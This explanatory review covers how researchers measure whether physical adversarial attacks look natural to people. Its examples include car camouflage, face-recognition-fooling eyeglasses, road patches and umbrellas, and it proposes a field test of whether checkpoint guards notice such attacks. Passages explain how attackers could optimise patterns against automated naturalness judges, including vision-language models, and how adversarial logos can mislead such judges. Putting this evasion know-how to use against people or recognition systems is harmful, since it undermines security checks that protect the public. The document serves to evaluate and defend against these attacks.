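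They showed each version against two backgrounds, in two light levels, from eight vertical and four horizontal angles, and at three distances. These combinations give 384 pictures of each version and 2,688 in total. The simulator let them change one condition at a time, which would be almost impossible on a real street.

The 126 participants sat about 70 centimetres from a 16-inch screen while an eye tracker recorded roughly 60 gaze points a second. They viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 pictures in eight short sessions, with 20-second breaks between them. Each picture received 15 ratings on average, before quality control.

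Clean cars scored 3.93, so participants did not find even unaltered simulated cars completely natural. MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, scored 2.77. AdvCam and DAS also scored far below the clean cars, although their designers had presented them as more natural than other attacks.

Lighting, distance and both viewing angles significantly affected the ratings, but the background did not. Cars looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light and from certain angles. Changing only these conditions raised naturalness by up to 34.73%, enough to turn a score of 2 into about 2.7. Photographing an attack from farther away can therefore raise its score more than many improvements to its design would.

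The conditions affected some attacks more than others. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at two of the four horizontal angles and at a distance of ten metres. Two studies could therefore rank these attacks in opposite orders simply because they placed the camera differently.

Three of the attacks use a natural picture to shape the pattern, and the choice of picture also affected their scores. UPC started from a bird, AdvCam from the cartoon character Pikachu and DAS from a smiling face. Replacing these with a cat, the picture that people found most natural on a car, improved the scores by 8.09%, 6.01% and 5.04%, respectively. The model that an attack was designed to fool made no significant difference.

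Eye tracking showed that pictures tended to get lower ratings when people's gaze concentrated on a few spots, and especially when they looked at the car more than at its surroundings. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a car look more natural by designing patterns that draw the eye elsewhere. The correlation doesn't establish this, because an odd pattern may both attract attention and earn a low rating, in which case moving people's gaze would not make it less odd. DAS was designed to escape human attention, but people looked at its pictures much as they looked at those from the other attacks.

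Li and colleagues recreated the attacks themselves, and for AdvCam and UPC they used similar pictures from the internet because the originals weren't available. The attacks' original designers might have produced better-looking versions. The ratings are also only for simulated cars.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

The table below puts the results for five attacks on one scale for a rough comparison of how real they look. On this scale, 0 is the lowest possible answer and 100 is the highest. For the patch by Lapid and colleagues, the table uses their own rescaled score.

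| Attack | What people judged | Other items in the test | Attack's score | Real items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCam (*Adversarial Camouflage*) | Natural and realistic, or not | Two other attacks | 81 | Not reported |
| Generator-based patch (Lapid and colleagues) | Naturalness, 1 to 7 | Patches from two other attacks | 72 | Not reported |
| AdvWT (Irshad and colleagues) | Realism, 1 to 5 | Real signs, lasers and shadows | 67 | 79 |
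| MeshAdv (Li and colleagues) | Naturalness, 1 to 5 | Clean cars, painted cars and four other attacks | 44 | 73 |
| AdvPP (Fazlija and colleagues) | Modified or real, −2 to +2 | Real photographs | 37 | 65 |

The order of the scores reflects how each study tested realism more than how realistic the attacks are. The two highest scores come from studies that report no score for real items.

The numbers also measure different things, since AdvCam's 81 is the share of favourable answers and AdvWT's 67 is an average rating. If everybody gave an image 4 out of 5, its average would convert to 75. If the same people had to choose between "natural" and "unnatural", they might all choose "natural", and the image would score 100.

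A fairer comparison subtracts each attack's score from that of the real items in the same study. AdvWT scored about 13 points below the real items, AdvPP 28 and MeshAdv 29. But the real items were traffic signs in one study, internet photographs in another and simulated cars in the third. AdvWT also appeared next to laser beams and crude shadows, which may have made its rust look more realistic by contrast, while participants who judged AdvPP saw no other attack.

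Even within a single study, the best measure is not obvious. SemAdv's altered images got a higher average realism rating than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap to the real photographs that the same people judged. Fazlija and colleagues warn that comparing attacks by their averages can be a problem because the values are relative, and they advise against reading much into small gaps.

Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) warns that people asked only about "naturalness" may each apply their own criteria, such as how attractive the photograph is. The study therefore showed participants examples of the manipulations and asked about a specific feature, such as the shape of a shadow on the floor. This makes answers more consistent, but it also tells people where to look, and a guard would not have that help. The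 same image will probably score lower on a specific question than on a general one.

AdvCam shows how much the setting can change a realism rating. In its designers' study, people called a backpack with another backpack's texture natural about four times out of five. In PAN, a car with an AdvCam pattern based on Pikachu scored far below a clean car. These results don't contradict each other, because the objects and patterns were different.

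The designers of AdvCam, AdvWT, the generator-based patch, the logo attack, the invisible patch and the face-swapping attack all found that people preferred their own method to the other attacks. Fazlija and colleagues tested only other people's attacks. So did Li and colleagues, except for DAS, which three of them had helped to design. In these two studies, which were also stricter in other ways, no attack came close to the real items. An attack can come first in its designers' study without any cheating, because they know best how to tune it, they choose the competitors, and a paper whose new attack comes second is less likely to appear. But such a result is weak evidence that the attack would do well elsewhere.

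A sound ranking would require the same people to judge all the attacks alongside the same real items. Li et al. and Fazlija et al. have both published their images, so other researchers could add images from a new attack. They would also have to collect new ratings for the old images, because the old ratings depend on what else people saw.

### Computed scores

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers calculate naturalness instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which describes a diffusion-made patch that disrupts robots, uses several such measures, including the total variation inside the patch and *boundary seam energy*, the average colour difference between neighbouring pixels on either side of the patch's edge. A low seam energy means that the patch blends smoothly into the scene. But a mug on a table looks natural despite its sharp edge, so a patch that successfully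 imitates a separate object would get a bad score.

Fazlija and colleagues compared eight computed measures with their human ratings. When they combined the measures into one score, it ranked the attacks in almost the reverse of the human order. NCF, whose garish colours people spotted most easily, came first, while AdvPP and ACA came last.

The number of images may partly explain this. Several of the measures compare a whole group of altered images with the group of real ones, and one of them, the *Fréchet distance*, tends to be larger when a group is small. NCF fooled the classifier in 92% of attempts and so contributed about 2,700 images, while AdvPP contributed about 240. NCF's distance was 147 and AdvPP's was 1,865, where lower is supposed to mean more realistic. NCF may therefore have scored better largely because it succeeded so often.

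Measures that score one image at a time avoid this problem, but they also did poorly. TOPIQ, a learned measure of picture quality, was the best of the 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original. Its correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for AdvPP and ACA.

### A network trained on people's ratings

Li and colleagues used the PAN ratings to train a network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), that predicts how natural a picture will look to people. Unlike SSIM or LPIPS, DPA doesn't need the original picture for comparison, so it could in principle be used to rate eyeglasses too.

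The network first turns a picture into a list of numbers. It also learns a typical list for each of the five ratings. By comparing the picture's list with these five, it estimates the probability pₗ that a person would choose rating l. The predicted score is the average

Score = Σ l · pₗ, for l from 1 to 5

If the probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, the score is 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20 + 1.20 + 0.50 = 3.25.

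Training reduces three kinds of error at once:

Loss = L_score + 8 · L_ratings + 3 · L_gaze

L_score is the squared difference between the predicted average and the real one. L_ratings measures how far the five probabilities are from the distribution of people's answers, because participants said they sometimes found two ratings equally suitable. L_gaze compares the parts of the picture that influence the network with the parts that people looked at. Networks trained without L_gaze often based their scores on irrelevant details in the background.

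Li and colleagues measured agreement with people by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Measure | Simulated cars | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| HyperIQA, an existing quality network, trained on PAN | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Plain network (ResNet-50) trained on PAN | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS, trained on PAN | 0.10 | −0.27 |

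Most of the improvement comes from training on human ratings. HyperIQA scored only 0.16 on the simulated cars before this training and 0.73 after it, and DPA's special design adds little to that.

The drop on real photographs is more serious. The 504 photographs showed the same seven versions of a car, and people rated them with the same method. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that DPA and people agree on which of two pictures looks more natural about 78% of the time. At 0.43, they agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network whose agreement with people drops this much between simulated and real cars would probably need new ratings to rate a different object, such as a pair of glasses.

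### Vision-language models as judges

Researchers can give a vision-language model the same instructions they would give people, so it needs no training on ratings. Fazlija and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 altered ones. It saw one image at a time and gave each a single number from −2 to +2.

The model gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. For four of the six attacks, it gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images, but the figure was only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. AdvPP's average rating was +0.50 from the model, on the "real" side of the scale, and −0.52 from people, on the "modified" side.

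GPT-4o was therefore least reliable on the most convincing attacks, which are the ones an attacker would choose. It was better at ranking the attacks. The rank correlation between the model's and people's average ratings of the altered images was about 0.77 across the six attacks, although six are too few for a precise figure. The researchers recommend such a model only as a first screen. If it rejects most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too, but they may also notice changes in images the model accepts.

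GPT-4o is now an old model. Zhang and colleagues had the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol rate their logos, and it ranked their attack first, as people did. But the paper's text gives no number for how closely the model's scores matched human scores on individual images, and agreement on the top attack is a weak check. Newer models can also be strongly biased, as Claude Opus 4.8 was in the study of AI-generated portraits. Anyone using a model as a judge needs to compare its ratings with human ratings of the same kind of attack.

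### Optimising against the judge

A model's scores can agree fairly well with people's ratings on a fixed set of images and still mislead an attacker who uses them to choose a design. On real photographs, the linear correlation between DPA's scores and people's ratings was 0.47. If an attacker picks a pattern with a DPA score two standard deviations above average, she should expect people to rate it only about 0.9 standard deviations above average. The rest of the high score is error in her favour. The same problem made the best 26% of eyeglasses look better than they probably were.

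Adjusting a pattern to raise its DPA score is riskier than using the score to choose among finished patterns. DPA is a neural network, so an attacker who has its weights can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Her search may then find a pattern that raises the score by exploiting a weakness in the network rather than by looking natural. DPA's weights would stay fixed, so it couldn't learn from such patterns during training as a GAN's discriminator can. Li and colleagues mention early attempts to use DPA to make attacks more natural. A high DPA score would be weak evidence that the resulting attacks looked better, so they would need new human ratings.

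A vision-language model is vulnerable too, even if the attacker has no access to its weights. At GPT-4o's price in June 2025, rating 10,000 candidate patterns would have cost about $17, while a full human study of one attack using Fazlija and colleagues' method costs about £215. The low price makes it practical to search for patterns that the model rates highly.

The attack may affect the judge even without such a search. Li and colleagues suspect that measures such as LPIPS did badly on the cars because patterns designed to fool one network also disturb the features that other networks extract. This is a particular concern with the logos by Zhang and colleagues, which are meant to mislead vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues optimised the logos against image classifiers, but when six vision-language models described the altered pictures, the descriptions included the attacker's chosen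 object as part of the scene in about 30% of ordinary images and 41% of infrared ones. These six models were older and smaller than GPT-6.1 Sol, which may well resist the logos. But without human ratings for comparison, a high naturalness score from such a judge could mean either that the logo looks ordinary or that it fooled the judge.

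## Testing whether anyone notices without being asked

In the eyeglass study, participants were asked to judge the frames, and they labelled 53% of the AGN frames as generated. A guard at an airport gate isn't asked to judge eyeglasses. She has a queue, a screen and other things to watch for, and may never form an opinion about a traveller's frames, so we can't infer that 53% of guards would become suspicious.

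A realism rating can overstate or understate an attack's risk to the wearer. It can overstate the risk because people asked to judge the frames look at them closely. Someone who sees a garish pair in passing may think only that the wearer has odd taste.

A rating can also make the attack seem less noticeable than it is. Participants saw flat patterns without a wearer or a setting. The frames that Sharif and colleagues wore were photo paper fixed to 3D-printed plastic, and a guard might notice a paper edge or a poor fit.

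Without a test, researchers can only offer opinions. In its review of related work, *Invisible Mask* (2018), which presents a rival attack using infrared light, calls the 2016 eyeglasses "so conspicuous" that they rouse suspicion in people nearby. Sharif and colleagues believed their results "strongly suggest" that attacks can go unnoticed or arouse no suspicion, but they had not yet run a user study.

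Asking a less leading question helps a little. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a study in which people said whether a picture of a sign was likely to appear in daily life. The researchers chose this wording to avoid suggesting an attack, but participants still had to examine the picture and judge it.

No published study appears to have tested adversarial eyeglasses on people who did not know there was anything to judge. The closest evidence comes from studies of altered roads, a patterned umbrella and silicone masks.

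### Drivers and altered roads

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), by Takami Sato and colleagues, presents a road patch with a pattern like dirt or white stains. The pattern makes an automatic lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane. A driver who becomes suspicious can take the wheel, so the researchers tested whether drivers would do so.

The researchers recruited 100 drivers online and told them the survey was about drivers' decisions on different road surfaces, such as patches and scratches, without mentioning security. Participants imagined that the system was steering and looked at still images from the driver's seat, showing the road 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 seconds before the attack succeeded. For each image, they said whether they would take over. They also answered the same question for a patch without the dirty pattern.

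Even with the most visible of three patterns, fewer than 25% of drivers would have taken over at any point. Fewer than 20% would have done so at 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's average reaction time to a hazard. For the two fainter patterns, that figure was below 15%, about the same as for the clean patch. The comparison with the clean patch is the most useful part of the study because it shows that some drivers distrust any patch, dirty or not.

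The cover story hid the attack but still directed people's attention to the road surface, so the study only partly tested whether people notice without being asked. The researchers also excluded anyone who would have taken over the driving on the unaltered road. That makes sense for an attack on people who trust these systems, but it removes the most cautious observers.

The answers also measure what people would do rather than what they notice, since a driver may see a strange pattern and still leave the system in control. Sato and colleagues nevertheless use the same answers to argue that most pedestrians would not find the patch suspicious from a similar distance. But pedestrians don't have to decide whether to take over the steering, and they might report a patch that a driver would drive over.

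*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) asked participants more pointedly whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. For a physical patch from earlier work, 80% said they would take over. Asking people about abnormal scenes encourages them to find one, but the wording may explain only part of the difference from the dirty-road study, because the patch and the driving system were also different.

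*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) comes closer to testing whether people notice an attack without being asked. In this attack, sunlight shines through two holes in a canopy on private land and casts bright stripes on the shaded road, which a lane-detection system detects as lane markings. Sixty people watched driving videos after being given a cover story about the weather, and 83.6% of participants did not notice the stripes.

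Some people may not have seen the stripes at all, while others may have seen them and taken them for ordinary sunlight. Either is good enough for the attacker. Someone wearing adversarial glasses likewise hopes that people will take them for ordinary glasses, since people can hardly overlook glasses on a face.

### An umbrella in a crowd

The closest study to one of a worn accessory is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which describes an umbrella with a pattern that fools drones that automatically follow a person. When the person opens the umbrella, the drone's software draws too small a box around its target. It registers this as the target moving away, so the drone flies closer. The person can then catch the drone with a net gun or make it crash.

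The researchers showed 200 people a video of a crowd in which somebody carried the umbrella. Afterwards, 58% had not noticed anyone holding an umbrella, and only 9.5% had paid it special attention. An open umbrella is much larger than a pair of glasses, but its size alone did not make most of them notice it.

This tests *incidental recall*, in which people describe something they had no reason to memorise. It cannot separate people who never saw the umbrella from those who saw it and forgot. That difference matters because a guard who must decide on the spot might act on a suspicion before forgetting it. The result is also better evidence about umbrellas in crowds than about the adversarial pattern, unless people answer differently when the same video shows a plain umbrella.

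### Masks that nobody expects

Psychologists have run more thorough tests with silicone masks that cover the whole head and look like real faces. In *Hyper-realistic face masks*, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017) seated a man on a bench in a university courtyard and asked passers-by for their impressions of him. He wore a realistic mask, an obvious party mask or no mask. The 407 participants, in Britain and Japan, stood about 5 or 20 metres away.

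Participants first rated the man's trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness, which made them look at his face. They then turned away and answered three increasingly pointed questions. The table shows how many mentioned or chose a mask. Ranges show the figures for the two distances.

| Question | Obvious mask | Realistic mask | Real face |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you think of that person? | 42–49% | 1.3% | 0% |
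| Did you notice anything unusual about the person? | 67–82% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Is this the condition with a mask or without one? | 96.5% | 42.5% | 8.6% |

Only two of the 160 people (1.3%) who saw a realistic mask mentioned it without a prompt, although they had just studied the man's face. When they had to say whether he wore a mask, 42.5% said he did, compared with 8.6% of those who saw a real face, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. The masks therefore looked somewhat different from real faces, but hardly anyone mentioned this until a question suggested it. A rating task would have measured the difference but not how rarely people mentioned it unprompted.

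More than half of the people who saw an obvious mask, such as a plain green Halloween mask, did not mention it when first asked an open question. They had almost certainly seen it, since nearly all of them answered the last question correctly. Some may have thought it too obvious to mention. Sanders and colleagues also counted only answers that contained the word "mask", so a remark that the man's skin looked strange would not have counted. Failing to mention something in answer to an open question is therefore weak evidence that a person didn't notice it, unless people do mention an obvious item when asked the same question.

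In two earlier experiments, the researchers hid one photograph of a mask among 19 of real faces. None of the 120 participants mentioned a mask in answer to the first two questions. The researchers then told them that one photograph showed a mask and let them see all 20 again. In the British group, 70% picked out the mask, but participants also picked an average of 2.5 real faces. Guards who are warned about adversarial glasses might likewise spot more of them but also stop many people wearing genuine glasses.

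People do better when their only task is to tell masks from faces. In *More human than human* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2019), participants chose between photographs of masks and of real faces. They were wrong 33% of the time after half a second of viewing and 20% of the time with no time limit.

*Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* comes closest to the conditions at an airport gate. Fifty-four visitors to the London Science Museum did a mock passport check on a masked traveller standing two metres away. When the researchers asked whether there was any reason to detain the traveller, 13% mentioned a mask, and a further 11% chose disguise from a list of possible reasons. After reading about fraud with masks, only 10% still thought the traveller was not wearing one. The visitors were not border officers, but they had to compare a face with a photograph, as officers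 do.

These rates don't transfer directly to eyeglasses. A silicone mask succeeds if it passes for skin, but people can see that someone is wearing glasses, so a bright pattern on the frames may attract more comments than a good mask. However, everyone knows that masks hide people's identity, while few people know that a pattern on glasses can fool a camera, so a guard who notices odd frames may have no reason to suspect deception.

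### Unattended objects and rare targets

Two findings from perception research help explain such results. One is *inattentional blindness*, the failure to see something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed 192 people a video of two teams passing basketballs and had them count one team's passes. During the video, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for about five seconds, and 46% of the observers did not notice the walker.

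Whether people noticed the gorilla depended partly on which team they were watching. When the gorilla was black, 58% of people counting for the team in black noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting for the team in white.

This applies well to a guard who watches a monitor for abandoned bags or fights, because her task doesn't involve examining faces. It applies less well to an officer who compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, because the glasses are on the face he is examining. The gorilla was also absurd, so anyone who saw it would know that something was odd, whereas a person could see most glasses without suspecting anything.

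The other finding is that people who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

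Attack frames would be far rarer at a gate than in the eyeglass study, so guards with the same skill would probably report a smaller share of them. But Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for and searched every picture, so the finding applies to guards whose managers have told them to look out for adversarial glasses. Most guards haven't been told to and aren't searching for the glasses, which should lower the rate further. Neither experiment gives a rate that can be applied to eyeglasses.

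### A noticing test for eyeglasses

A direct test would show the glasses to staff while they work. Like a rating task, it would need equally bold but harmless items for comparison. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) compared an adversarial traffic cone with a normal cone and two harmless cones with broken shapes. People generally considered the adversarial cone at least as innocent as the normal one and less suspicious than some of the broken ones.

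The equivalent for glasses is an ordinary pair that other people have already rated as equally unusual. A test could work as follows:

1. Staff agree to take part in a study of checkpoint work. The researchers do not say that it concerns glasses until the end.
2. Staff do their normal job with a normal queue. Among many ordinary travellers is one actor, who wears attack frames, equally unusual ordinary frames, plain frames or joke glasses with a false nose. The actors take turns with all four, so that a strange-looking actor does not make one kind of glasses seem worse.
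3. The recognition system runs as usual and displays the name that the attack produces, because a wrong name may draw attention to the wearer.
4. Researchers record whether the guard looks twice, asks a question or stops the actor.
5. Soon afterwards, they ask the guard what she remembers about the last few travellers, then whether anyone seemed unusual, then what she thought of the glasses. Only the last question mentions fooling a camera.
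6. Somebody who does not know which glasses the guard saw sorts her answers by rules that the researchers fixed in advance. The rules separate mentioning the glasses, finding them odd and suspecting a trick.

The joke glasses show whether the questions work. If guards don't mention even those, their silence about the attack frames is little evidence that the frames went unnoticed. The same plan works for a guard who watches a camera feed, if the video is shown at its usual size and resolution. An eye tracker could show whether she looked at the attack frames, but not what she thought of them.

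Each guard can take part only once, because the later questions give the purpose away. The number of guards therefore limits what the test can show. Suppose that n guards see the attack frames and none of them notices anything odd. If the true noticing rate is p and the guards are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

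(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 guards, p is 0.0495, so the test would rule out rates above about 5% at this level of confidence, but it would not show that the rate is zero. If one of the 59 noticed, the bound would rise to about 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require 299 guards, none of whom noticed. The result would hold only for the frames, actors and checkpoint in the test.

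A rate of 5% may still be too high for the attacker. If she passes 20 guards, and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Comparing the attack frames with the unusual ordinary ones requires more people. If 15% of guards would notice something odd about the attack frames and 5% about the ordinary ones, the researchers would need about 140 guards in each group, or 280 in total, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. All of them would have to be working guards who don't tell each other what the study is about.

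### Taking the glasses off

A checkpoint can avoid the problem by changing its procedure. In the first version of their AGN paper, Sharif and colleagues wrote that they had taken steps to tell the US Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for airport security, about their findings. They suggested that it require people to remove glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before face recognition.

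Under such a rule, it doesn't matter whether the glasses look ordinary, because every traveller has to take glasses off and no guard has to become suspicious. The wearer also loses her innocent explanation, since keeping any glasses on would break the rule. Staff still have to enforce it, but seeing whether someone is wearing glasses is much easier than judging whether the pattern on them is adversarial.

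The rule covers only what people can easily take off. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues also attacked a face detector, the software that finds faces in an image before a recogniser identifies them. They added items such as glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, black paint under the eyes and a winter hat to 20 photographs, then altered the pixels slightly. The detector missed all 20 faces. The test was digital, but the items included lenses and face paint, which a traveller can't easily take off. Makeup is also hard to remove, and a realistic silicone mask would get past the rule unless somebody noticed it.

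Having people remove their glasses also requires their cooperation, so it suits a passport gate or a staffed entrance, where each person stops in front of a camera. Police who use face recognition on a busy street cannot have everyone take off their glasses, so it still matters there whether an operator or a passer-by notices an attacker's glasses.
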